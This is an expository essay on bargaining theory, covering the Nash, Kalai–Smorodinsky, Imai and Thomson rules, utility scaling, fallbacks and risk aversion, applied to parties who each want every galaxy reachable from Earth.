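# Bargaining when every party's best outcome is to have everything

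## Bargaining rules and a prize that everyone wants whole

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones, such as a firm and a union settling a wage. Since 1950, economists have proposed several bargaining rules, which are formal procedures that take a description of such a situation and return one outcome, meant either as a fair settlement or as a prediction of where negotiation would end. Some rules compare what each party gets with the best it could have got. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, for example, picks the best outcome at which every party gets the same fraction of its maximum.

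In a wage negotiation, the firm's best outcome is the lowest wage at which people still turn up, and the workers' best outcome is the highest wage the firm can survive. Now suppose two parties each want every galaxy that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. Both measure their outcomes against control of all those galaxies, which at most one of them can have. It isn't obvious how bargaining rules would then divide the galaxies. The shared benchmark might lead to equal shares, or it might cancel out and leave no basis for choosing a division. A lot depends on the fact that the benchmark is measured in utility rather than in galaxies.

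### Utility and its arbitrary scale

In this theory, utility is a number that represents a party's choices, including choices between gambles. Suppose the two parties are Ada and Ben, and Ada's utility is 1 if she gets everything and 0 if she gets nothing. To find her utility for half, we offer her a choice between half for certain and a lottery ticket that gives her everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, then adjust p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.5, her utility for half is 0.5. If she were more easily contented, she might prefer the certain half until p reached 0.95, and her utility for half would be 0.95. Repeating this for every possible share gives a curve.

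The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Assigning 32 to "nothing" and 212 to "everything" would describe Ada's preferences equally well, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Two utility functions u and u′ express the same preferences over lotteries if u = au′ + b for some numbers a > 0 and b (Treutlein 2023, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*).

This freedom is harmless for one party alone, but it matters when a rule compares two parties. Suppose Ada's numbers run from 0 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 1,000, and a rule selects the outcome with the largest total. If each party values every extra galaxy as much as the last, Ben gets everything, and he could have arranged that by changing his units. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* objects that parties can manipulate plain addition by restating their utilities, and that strictly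 speaking it has no definite answer. Weighting everyone equally doesn't solve the problem. In a forum comment on the economist John Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, Treutlein points out that equal weights are undefined until we choose a way to put the utility functions on one scale.

So the scale has to come from somewhere, and a party's own best outcome is one place to get it. Write d for the party's utility if no agreement comes about, U for its utility at its best outcome, and u for its utility at the outcome under discussion. Its fraction of ideal is then

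(u − d) / (U − d).

Ben gains nothing by multiplying all his utilities by a thousand and adding seven, because the sevens subtract away and the thousands divide out.

The drawback of this scaling is that having everything gets a value of exactly 1 for both Ada and Ben, however strongly each feels about galaxies. If it makes sense to say that Ada wants them desperately and Ben only mildly, the scaled numbers don't reflect that difference. They do reflect the shape of each party's curve between nothing and everything, and where each party stands if talks fail.

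### Two parties and one resource

Ada and Ben are dividing a single resource, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. On a graph with Ada's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, every possible agreement is a point. The feasible set is all of these points, including those for agreements to hold a lottery. If each of them values every extra bit of the resource as much as the last, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

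The corner (0, 0) is the disagreement point, the utilities that the parties get without a deal. It needn't be zero in general, and choosing it is its own problem. Treutlein distinguishes a default in which each party simply pursues its own aims from a threat point, in which each picks its fallback action to improve its bargaining position.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. In the triangle, the efficient outcomes are the points on the sloping edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where Ada and Ben have shared out the whole resource. The ideal point, (1, 1), combines each party's highest attainable utility. It lies outside the triangle because Ada and Ben can't both have the whole resource. At an equal split, each party's fraction of ideal is 0.5.

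In these terms, a bargaining rule is a function that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one point of the feasible set. The classical rules use no other information, so galaxies, ownership and history matter only so far as they shape the set of utilities.

### Wanting more, and wanting it for what

So far, Ada and Ben have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that each of them is indifferent between getting half the reachable universe for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of getting all of it and a 50% chance of getting nothing. If the chance of getting everything rises to 51%, they prefer the gamble.

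Few people's private wants look like this. Suppose instead that Ben has satiable values, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies him almost completely. The first 1% of the resource brings him to a utility of 0.9, and the other 99% adds the remaining 0.1 at an even rate. More is still always a little better for Ben, and his ideal point is still to have everything. But he would now turn down an 89% chance of everything to keep his 1%. On the graph, the straight edge of the triangle bulges outward to a corner at (0.99, 0.9), where Ada holds 99% of the resource and both are close to their ideals.

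Values with diminishing returns and no ceiling fall between these extremes. Treutlein's worked example has one party whose utility is linear in resources and another that needs x²/2 units of resource to get x units of utility, so doubling the second party's utility always takes four times the resources.

Bargaining also depends on what each party wants the resources for. Ada may want galaxies for herself, or she may want the universe arranged in a certain way, say with as many happy lives as possible, and not care who owns which part. If she cares only about the arrangement, Ben's share has value to her too. Suppose Ben's use of a galaxy produces, by her standards, 40% of the value that her own use would. Then she gets 0.4 instead of 0 if Ben takes everything, and 0.7 from an equal split. If their aims are identical, both are equally satisfied whether Ada or Ben gets everything, so the ideal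 point is feasible and they have nothing to bargain about.

Ada may find what Ben would do with a galaxy worse than leaving it empty. Her worst outcome is then Ben getting every galaxy, which is worse for her than a failed negotiation that leaves the galaxies to nobody. A rule that measures her gains from the disagreement point will therefore use a different scale from a rule that measures them from her worst outcome, even though her best outcome is at the top of both.

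### How much "everything" is

Physics limits the prize. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and nothing sent from here, not even light, can ever reach places beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. On the standard cosmological model, it is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies (rounded up from 17.5 billion because the count is so uncertain) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones astronomers can currently observe.

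Other estimates are fairly close. Astronomers express such distances as redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. Ord puts the boundary at a redshift of 1.8, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same figure. *A Map of the Universe*, an earlier calculation, gives 1.69 and estimates that a signal sent now would ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

An equal division among the slightly more than 8 billion people alive would give each person about two and a half galaxies, or between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion stars. *A Map of the Universe* puts the Milky Way at around 200 billion stars, so even the low figure is more than half the stars in our galaxy.

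These upper bounds are possibly very loose. Reachable matter grows with the cube of travel speed, so spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed, and the share per person would drop to between 125 million and 12.5 billion stars. Ord also notes that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. The best outcome also depends on the project. A party that needed all its matter in one place could use at most about 2 billion galaxies, because matter from further away could not be brought back.

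Delaying an agreement would shrink the prize very little. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, which is one part in 5 billion of the total. A century of negotiation would lose around 300 galaxies out of 20 billion. Parties who care about the total and are in no hurry to enjoy it would have little reason to accept worse terms for a quicker agreement.

The bargaining rules depend most on the prize being finite. A party with linear values and unlimited resources has no highest attainable utility, so it has no ideal point and no fraction of ideal. Ord's limits are based on the assumption that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and he says the analysis will have to be redone if that is wrong. Treutlein, who considers a universe much larger than the reachable part, assumes that utilities are finite but lists this as a problem because the universe may well be infinite.

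### Who has asked, and what the answer could be

Some work on this question concerns AI systems that serve several principals, meaning people or institutions with a claim to direct them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy one very powerful system together, and a couple buying a household robot. If the parties can't agree on what the machine will do for each of them, they may build separate, competing ones. Critch lets the machine choose between whole policies by a single random draw at the start, which makes the feasible set convex, as bargaining theory requires. He shows that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If the parties hold the same beliefs, the weights can stay fixed and the parties can bargain over them directly, but if their beliefs differ, efficiency requires the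 weights to shift over time toward whichever party better predicted the machine's observations.

The other group writes about cooperation between civilizations too far apart ever to communicate. The idea is that if two such civilizations reason in similar ways, each can take its own willingness to compromise as evidence that the other will compromise too. Since they can't negotiate, they have to work out which compromise to make by reasoning alone. Treutlein therefore looks for a rule natural enough that such civilizations would arrive at it independently. *Gains from trade*, a related online essay on bargaining between very unequal parties, takes a party's best outcome to be complete control over the other party's decisions, and counts the gain from the default to that outcome as 1. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets such scales in terms of how much a party would give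 to move from the default to controlling every decision.

One possible answer to the puzzle is equal division. If Ada and Ben both value galaxies linearly and start from nothing, giving each the same fraction of their ideal outcome means giving each half the galaxies. The Nash solution of 1950, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, gives the same result.

Relative utilitarianism can produce a tie. It scales each party's utility from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best and maximizes the sum. If Ada gets a share x of the galaxies, the other party gets the rest, and both utilities are linear, the sum is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x. An equal split therefore ties with giving Ada every galaxy.

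The shape of the utilities could also lead to a very unequal division. With the satiable Ben described above, giving both parties the same fraction of their ideal means Ada gets about 91% of the galaxies and Ben gets 9%, which puts each at 0.91 of their ideal. Whether this counts as equal treatment depends on whether we want to equalize satisfaction or galaxies. Maximizing the sum of the scaled utilities would leave Ben with only 1%.

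Being easily satisfied doesn't always leave a party with fewer resources, however. A reader's comment on *Gains from trade* describes Alice and Bob, who each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is linear in the resource. So is Bob's up to one unit, but beyond that he gains only a ninth as much per unit, and beyond 1.9 units nothing. Bob can therefore gain at most 0.1 over the default, while Alice can gain 1. Scaling both maximum gains to 1 multiplies Bob's utility by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, his scaled utility rises by 10/9 per unit, while Alice's always rises by 1, so a rule that maximizes the sum of the scaled gains gives Bob 1.9 of the 2 units and leaves Alice with a tenth of what she owned. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions would leave both where they started, because neither can gain without the other losing.

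## 1950 to 1975: measuring gains against each party's best outcome

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the rule that founded bargaining theory. His rule doesn't use the parties' best outcomes, yet it divides a prize that both parties want whole in the same way as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which measures each party's gain against its best outcome. The conditions behind each rule explain why they agree in this case and when they differ.

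### Nash's axioms and the product rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much satisfaction each of two people should expect from an opportunity to make a deal. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences. He didn't model offers and counteroffers. Instead he listed conditions that the outcome should meet, which economists call axioms, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In modern terms there are four:

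- Efficiency: the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same after the parties swap places, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set of options, they still choose it after some of the other options disappear.

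Nash defended the last of these by imagining two people who agree on which outcome in a large set is fair. They should be willing to promise each other not to pursue anything outside a smaller set that contains that outcome.

The Nash solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own arbitrary scale. The product is 60, and no other swap has a larger one.

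The proof starts by choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such an outcome with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing the extra outcomes doesn't change this choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

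Nash's 1950 paper ends with the case of two people who can pay each other and whose utility rises linearly with money. Their feasible set is the same triangle as Ada and Ben's, and Nash's solution gives both the same profit. In effect, the paper already included equal division of a prize that both sides want whole, though the prize was money rather than galaxies.

### An objection to ignoring unused options

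Suppose Ada and Ben have settled on half the galaxies each under the Nash solution, and then a law bars Ben from holding more than 60%. The solution stays the same because the equal split is still available, even though Ben's best outcome has become much worse.

Economists have criticized independence of irrelevant alternatives since at least 1957, but ignoring best outcomes can have an even stranger effect. Suppose that Ada and Ben can give everything to one of them, carry out a joint plan that gives each a utility of 0.75, or hold a lottery over these options. The Nash solution is the joint plan. Then they discover a better plan that gives Ada 1 and Ben 0.7. For any utility Ada receives, Ben can now get at least as much as before. If Ada gets 0.75, for instance, a lottery between the new plan and giving Ben everything gives him 0.775. But the Nash solution is now the new plan, so the improvement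 in Ben's opportunities lowers his utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

This kind of case led Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, to replace the axiom. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, draw a similar pair of problems in which the larger feasible set lowers one party's payoff from 0.7 to 0.65. They also repeat William Thomson's remark that economists probably adopted Nash's rule because it is easy to calculate rather than because of its axioms.

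The replacement axiom is individual monotonicity. A party must not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other party's best outcome stays equally good. In the example, Ada's best outcome is worth 1 both before and after the discovery, so Ben shouldn't lose.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem

The rule that satisfies this axiom predates it. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, credits the rule to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1953 as well as to Kalai and Smorodinsky. On the graph, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and stop where it leaves the feasible set. Every point on the line gives both parties the same fraction of ideal, so the stopping point is the best outcome with equal fractions. With the joint plan that gives Ada 1 and Ben 0.7, both get about 0.77, so Ben gains a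 little from the discovery. They can reach this outcome by a lottery between that plan and giving Ben everything.

For two parties, Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that no other rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity together. The argument, as Kıbrıs presents it, again starts by choosing units, this time so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Their rule then chooses some point (x, x) on the diagonal between these points. The smaller feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x, x) is symmetric, so any rule that meets the axioms must choose (x, x) from it. The full set contains this smaller set and has the same ideal point, so monotonicity requires that each party still get at least x. But (x, x) is efficient in the full set, so no other feasible outcome gives both parties that much, and the rule must choose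 (x, x) there too.

According to Kıbrıs, the economist Alvin Roth later observed that the proof only uses expansions of the feasible set that leave both parties' best outcomes unchanged, so the theorem holds under a weaker axiom limited to those expansions. This axiom fits a contest for the universe well, because Ada's best outcome is to have everything and so is Ben's, and discovering a new compromise doesn't change that. The Nash solution violates even the weaker axiom, as the better joint plan shows.

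### Equal shares of a prize that everyone wants whole

Now let n parties divide the reachable universe, with nothing for anyone if they fail to agree. Party i gets a share sᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. Its utility is kᵢsᵢ, where kᵢ is a positive number that depends on the units of its scale. Its best outcome is a share of 1, which is worth kᵢ, so its fraction of ideal is

kᵢsᵢ / kᵢ = sᵢ.

The units cancel, so a party's fraction of its ideal outcome is its share of the universe. Equal fractions therefore mean equal shares, and each of the n parties gets 1/n.

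The Nash solution maximizes the product of the utilities, which is (k₁ × … × kₙ) × (s₁ × … × sₙ). The product of the units, k₁ × … × kₙ, is the same for every division, so the solution maximizes the product of the shares. Because the shares have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal. With two parties, for example, 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, while 0.6 × 0.4 is 0.24. So the Nash solution also gives each party 1/n.

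Kıbrıs works through a two-party version in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Both rules set the tariff at one half, and they still do if the Union's utility is 2(1 − t). Under the egalitarian rule, which equalizes the parties' gains without scaling them first, the doubling counts as a real increase in the Union's gain and raises the tariff to two thirds.

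This result doesn't require linear values. Suppose each additional galaxy matters less than the one before, but everyone's utility curve has the same shape, so that party i's utility is kᵢv(sᵢ). Equal fractions of ideal still require equal shares, and equal shares still maximize the product of the utilities, but each party gets closer to its ideal. Two parties with linear values each get 0.5 of their ideal. If their utility rises with the square root of their share, they each get about 0.71. Two copies of the satiable Ben, who reaches 0.9 with his first 1% of the galaxies, would each get about 0.95.

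Only the zero and the unit cancel in this way. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to choose among designs with several conflicting objectives, and they note that taking the logarithm of one objective can move the solution. Taking the logarithm of Ada's utility would change which gambles she accepts, so it would no longer represent the same preferences.

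Raiffa had another idea, which gives the same answer by a different method. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) describes it as a gradual distribution. Ada and Ben start with nothing, and each can gain at most 1, so they take the same tiny amount each. They then work out how much each could still gain if the other kept their share so far, and divide the next tiny amount in proportion to those possible gains. In the linear case, if Ada has x and Ben has y, either can still gain at most 1 − x − y. Their possible gains therefore stay equal throughout, and they finish with half each.

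### A coin toss as the minimum

If Ada and Ben have linear values, tossing a coin for the whole universe gives each of them half of their ideal on average, just as an equal split does. They are indifferent between the two agreements, which are the same point on the graph, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions can't distinguish between them. Nash noted that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

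For some parties the coin toss is better. Suppose both have projects that pay off mainly at full scale, and each party's utility is the square of its share. An equal split gives each a utility of 0.25, whereas the coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Both rules therefore select the coin toss. They treat the parties equally by giving them equal chances, but one party ends up with every galaxy.

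The same lottery sets a minimum for what the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party in any bargaining problem of this kind. If each of n parties gets its best outcome with probability 1/n, and no party finds another's best outcome worse than having no agreement, each can expect at least 1/n of its ideal gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its ideal gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. Because the lottery is feasible, the fraction is at least 1/n.

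The Nash solution also meets this minimum, although its definition does not use the parties' ideals. In the units of Nash's proof, the solution is (1, 1) and no feasible outcome has a sum above 2. If each party must get at least 0, neither can get more than 2, so the solution gives each at least half of its ideal. With n parties, the sum is at most n, and by the same reasoning each gets at least 1/n of its ideal.

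The worst case is when all n parties want the same prize and value each share in proportion to its size. Each party then gets some fraction of its best outcome, and these fractions always add up to 1, so no party can get more than 1/n unless another gets less. With 8 billion people, an equal split would give each person one eight-billionth of their best outcome. Parties who want different things, or who value additional amounts less as they get more, can all do better than they would in a lottery that gives each an equal chance of getting everything.

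### Distance from the ideal point

Another way to use the ideal point is to choose the feasible outcome closest to it. Yu proposed a family of rules that do this in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973). Kıbrıs gives the formula for the distance, which raises each party's shortfall from its best outcome, Uᵢ − uᵢ, to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root.

If utilities are linear and everyone's best outcome is worth 1, a party with share sᵢ has a shortfall of 1 − sᵢ. For p = 1, the distance is the sum of the shortfalls. With two parties, it is 1 for an equal split, for a 70% to 30% division, and for giving everything to one of them. With n parties, it is n − 1 for every division that leaves nothing over, so all such divisions tie. Kıbrıs's version of the family excludes this case by allowing only exponents above 1.

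For p = 2 the distance is about 0.71 for the equal split, 0.76 for 70% to 30%, and 1 for giving everything to one party. Any exponent above 1 makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total, so equal division is the only split that minimizes the distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest shortfall matters. Kapeller and Steinerberger identify this limit as the equal-loss rule, which leaves both parties equally far from their best outcomes and also gives Ada and Ben half each.

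A small change can break the tie at p = 1. In an example that Steinerberger uses, Ada's best outcome leaves Ben with a small positive utility, say 0.01, instead of zero. Minimizing the sum of shortfalls is the same as maximizing the sum of utilities. Ada's best outcome now has the largest sum, 1.01, so p = 1 selects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution hardly changes, giving each about 0.503.

Yu's rules also depend on the units of utility, unlike the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If Ada doubles all her utilities, her shortfalls double too, and the rule with p = 2 now gives her 80% of the galaxies. The rule returns to equal division only if we first scale each party's utilities so that their best outcome has utility 1. This scaling is needed even though both parties' best outcome is to have all the galaxies, because the rule measures shortfalls in utility.

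### What counts as attainable when fallbacks differ

So far, no one has had anything to fall back on. Suppose instead that without an agreement, Ada would get 20% of the galaxies, Ben would get 10%, and the remaining 70% would go to waste. Both value galaxies linearly. What is the best that Ada could get?

One answer is that Ada's best outcome is 90%, because Ben would refuse any deal that left him with less than his 10%. By the same reasoning, Ben's best is 80%. Kıbrıs uses these limited ideals to define the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Each can gain at most 70 percentage points, so each gains 35, which leaves Ada with 55% and Ben with 45%. The Nash solution gives the same split.

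The other answer is that Ada's best outcome is simply to have everything, whether or not Ben would accept it. Kıbrıs attributes this variant to Kalai and Rosenthal in 1978. With unlimited ideals Ada could gain at most 0.8 and Ben at most 0.9, and equal fractions require

(a − 0.2) / 0.8 = (b − 0.1) / 0.9, with a + b = 1.

The solution gives Ada about 0.529 and Ben about 0.471, which puts each of them 41% of the way from fallback to ideal. Ada still benefits from her better fallback, but by less. Because she starts higher, she has less left to gain, so the same percentage gives her a smaller gain than Ben's.

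The choice between limited and unlimited ideals matters more when the parties differ more in what they could secure alone. If Ada could secure 60% of the galaxies alone and Ben none, limited ideals would give Ada 80% and Ben 20%, while unlimited ideals would give them about 71% and 29%.

The two definitions are easy to confuse. Kapeller and Steinerberger work through a problem with the same fallbacks of 0.2 and 0.1 but a feasible set that favours the first party. They define each ideal in words as the maximum over the whole feasible set, which would give a solution of about 0.69 and 0.65, but they print 0.733 and 0.633, which follows from limited ideals. In their design problems, Binois and colleagues take each ideal from all possible designs, regardless of fallbacks, and warn that the result depends strongly on the choice of disagreement point.

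"Control of every reachable galaxy" is naturally an unlimited ideal, since it is the most a party could physically get, regardless of what the others would accept. If nobody has a fallback, the unlimited ideal is the same as the best outcome the others would accept.

### Does wanting everything support an equal claim?

Steinerberger sums up the case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by saying that if each party could hypothetically reach a payoff of 1, they deserve equal shares. This is appealing when Ada and Ben are dividing galaxies, since either could have had everything and neither seems to have the better claim.

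The problem is that the scaling produces both payoffs of 1. Under the law that bars Ben from holding more than 60% of the galaxies, his best outcome is 60% and Ada's is 100%, but both are 1 on the scaled graph. Giving each of them an equal fraction of their best outcome leaves Ada with 62.5% and Ben with 37.5%. It isn't clear why the law should reduce Ben's share by an eighth of the universe. He has arguably lost real opportunities, but he could never have held more than 60% without Ada's consent, which she would have refused.

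When both parties have linear values and no fallback, the feasible set is symmetric. Any efficient rule that treats the parties alike and returns a single point must then give each party half the value of its best outcome, whether or not the rule refers to best outcomes. So the fact that several rules produce equal division is little evidence about whether best outcomes are the right benchmark.

A better test is a lopsided feasible set in which both best outcomes are still worth 1. Steinerberger calculates that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be at most about 0.37 apart on the scaled graph. They are this far apart when Ben can have his full ideal while Ada still gets half of hers. The Nash solution is that outcome, (0.5, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds, so Ben gives up a third of his ideal to raise Ada by a sixth of hers. Raiffa's gradual procedure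 ends at roughly 0.6 for Ada and 0.8 for Ben. Steinerberger thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives no weight to Ben's advantage and the Nash solution perhaps gives it too much. The fact that each party could have reached 1 doesn't settle this, because it is true under all three rules.

The equal shares seem to depend more on each party's power to refuse than on what it could imagine having. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a single good, and the other accepts or rejects each proposal. Kıbrıs reports that as the parties become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, which is half each when each party's value is linear in its share. Each party only compares the current offer with what it could get by refusing, so neither has to think about owning the whole good.

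Changing the fallbacks changes the shares, even when everyone's wishes stay fixed. Ben wants every galaxy in each of these cases. If neither party can get anything alone, he gets half. If Ada can secure 60% without him, he gets 20% or 29%, depending on how the ideal is defined. If she can take everything without him, he gets nothing under either definition. Similarly, adding a third person who wants the whole universe reduces Ada's share from a half to a third only because, in these models, that person's refusal would leave all three with nothing.

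## 1977 to 1983: more parties, a fixed supply and unequal appetites

The formulas for both rules and Nash's theorem work for any number of parties, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem holds only for two. With three or more parties, their solution can waste resources. Whether it would in a contest for the universe depends on what the parties want the galaxies for.

### A third party who doesn't mind who wins

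Suppose Ada and Ben each want the galaxies for themselves and value them linearly. Cleo wants every galaxy used and doesn't care who uses it. If Ada gets a share a and Ben gets a share b, Cleo's utility is a + b, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every galaxy is used. Ada and Ben would each reach 1 by getting everything, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution must give all three parties the same fraction of their ideal outcome, so a = b = a + b, which is possible only if a and b are both 0. Any galaxy that Ada or Ben uses puts Cleo ahead of at least one of them. The solution therefore leaves every galaxy empty, even though an equal split between Ada and Ben would give them 0.5 each and Cleo 1.

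In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Roth (1979) used this feasible set, without the galaxies, to prove that no rule for three or more parties can together satisfy efficiency, symmetry and even the weak form of monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same.

Every efficient outcome in Cleo's problem gives her a utility of 1. Suppose the feasible set is enlarged to include every outcome in which each party gets between 0 and 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2. The new set contains the old one and has the same ideal point. It is also symmetric among the three parties, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each of them two thirds. Enlarging the set therefore lowers Cleo's utility from 1 to two thirds, which monotonicity forbids.

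This problem cannot arise with two parties, because their efficient outcomes run from one party's best outcome to the other's and so must cross the line of equal fractions.

Roth notes that the failure is milder if parties can throw utility away. Cleo could then agree to throw away half of hers, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). No alternative is better for all three, which economists call weak efficiency. But the waste is still odd, since Cleo could have 1 without making anyone else worse off.

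### Raising the lowest fraction first

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, kept the ideal point as the benchmark and changed what happens to such free gains. His rule maximizes the lowest fraction of its ideal that any party receives. If several outcomes tie, it picks those with the highest second-lowest fraction, and so on. The procedure is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. In Cleo's problem it selects (0.5, 0.5, 1).

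Imai proved that only this rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and weakened versions of the two axioms on which Nash differed from Kalai and Smorodinsky. The first weakened axiom requires that removing unused options leave the outcome unchanged, but only if the ideal point also stays the same. The second, individual monotonicity, applies only between problems that are comparable in a sense he defines. He also presents the result as a way to derive the principle of putting the worst-off first, which is associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Here the worst-off are the parties with the lowest fraction of their ideal, even though they may well own the most galaxies.

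The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be inefficient even when each party's best outcome leaves the others with nothing. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which three parties can give everything to one of them, adopt a plan worth 0.6 to each, or adopt a plan worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the plan worth 0.6 to each, while Imai's rule picks the other plan.

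The division is guaranteed to be efficient because the parties are dividing one resource, each cares only about its own share, and each always wants a little more. If any galaxies were left over, everyone's fraction could rise, so the rule allocates all of them. One party can then gain only by taking galaxies from another. Imai's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore give the same division when parties compete only for galaxies.

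Goel and Krishnaswamy also designed a procedure that leads to Imai's outcome even if the person running it doesn't know the parties' preferences, as long as the parties know each other's. It consists of a branching series of choices, each between two outcomes, and if everyone plays well, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties. Their proof assumes that each party's best outcome gives the others nothing beyond the disagreement point, which they describe as a standard assumption for such procedures. Ada and Ben meet this assumption, but Cleo doesn't, because she is fully satisfied when the other two share.

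### Making room for one more

In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), William Thomson asked what should happen when more people arrive and the supply stays the same. Four of his axioms are familiar or nearly so. The outcome must be efficient and must not depend on the scales used to measure utility. It also must not depend on the parties' names, so a newcomer counts the same as a founder. Continuity requires that a slight change in the feasible set changes the outcome only slightly.

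The fifth axiom concerns groups of different sizes. If admitting a newcomer requires sacrifices, everyone already present should contribute. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter from Thomson's later book with Terje Lensberg, describes this as solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as everyone else's, and the original group's own opportunities haven't changed. No original member may end up better off because of the arrival.

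Thomson proved that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, extended to any number of parties, satisfies all five. Given Roth's example, efficiency has to mean weak efficiency here, unless the theory excludes problems like Cleo's. Imai's rule doesn't satisfy all five because it isn't continuous. Suppose parties can throw utility away, and raising Cleo from 0.5 to 1 lowers Ada's and Ben's utilities by a billionth instead of leaving them unchanged. Ada and Ben would then fall below 0.5, so this tiny change in the feasible set would make Imai's rule give Cleo 0.5 instead of her ideal of 1.

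When everyone wants the whole universe and values it linearly, solidarity requires only a small sacrifice from each member of a large population. If 8 billion people held equal shares, each would give up only between about 16 and 1,600 stars to make room for one more, on Ord's estimates of the number of reachable stars. The Nash solution would require the same sacrifice. It satisfies the solidarity axiom whenever parties divide one resource, care only about their own shares and don't value additional amounts more than earlier ones, so the axiom gives no reason to prefer either rule in that case.

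The rules give different results when a newcomer shares someone's aims. Suppose Ada and Ben each hold half the galaxies, and Dora arrives, who wants exactly what Ada wants done with them. Ada's galaxies now satisfy two people, so if Ben's share is b, the product of the three utilities is b(1 − b)², which is largest at b = 1/3. The Nash solution therefore raises the share for Ada's project from a half to two thirds, and the whole increase comes from Ben's share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at half each. Someone who thinks that a project with more supporters deserves more resources will probably prefer the Nash solution here, but Thomson's axiom rules out that view.

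### The price of caution

So far the parties' curves have mostly had the same shape. From 1977 onward economists studied what happens if one party is more risk-averse than the other, meaning that it turns down every gamble the other would turn down and some that the other would take. Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, credits Yakar Kannai with noticing in 1977 that the Nash solution penalizes the more risk-averse party. Peters finds it surprising that almost all bargaining solutions do the same. In 1981 Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved this for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, in two theorems that Rausser and Simon (2016) restate in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*.

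The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ada and Ben equal fractions of the utility each would get from having everything. Ben's utility is scaled to run from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If he becomes more cautious, he needs a higher chance of everything before he will give up a guaranteed share, so his utility rises at every share in between. At the old division he is then closer to his ideal than Ada is to hers, and he must give her some of his galaxies to make the fractions equal again.

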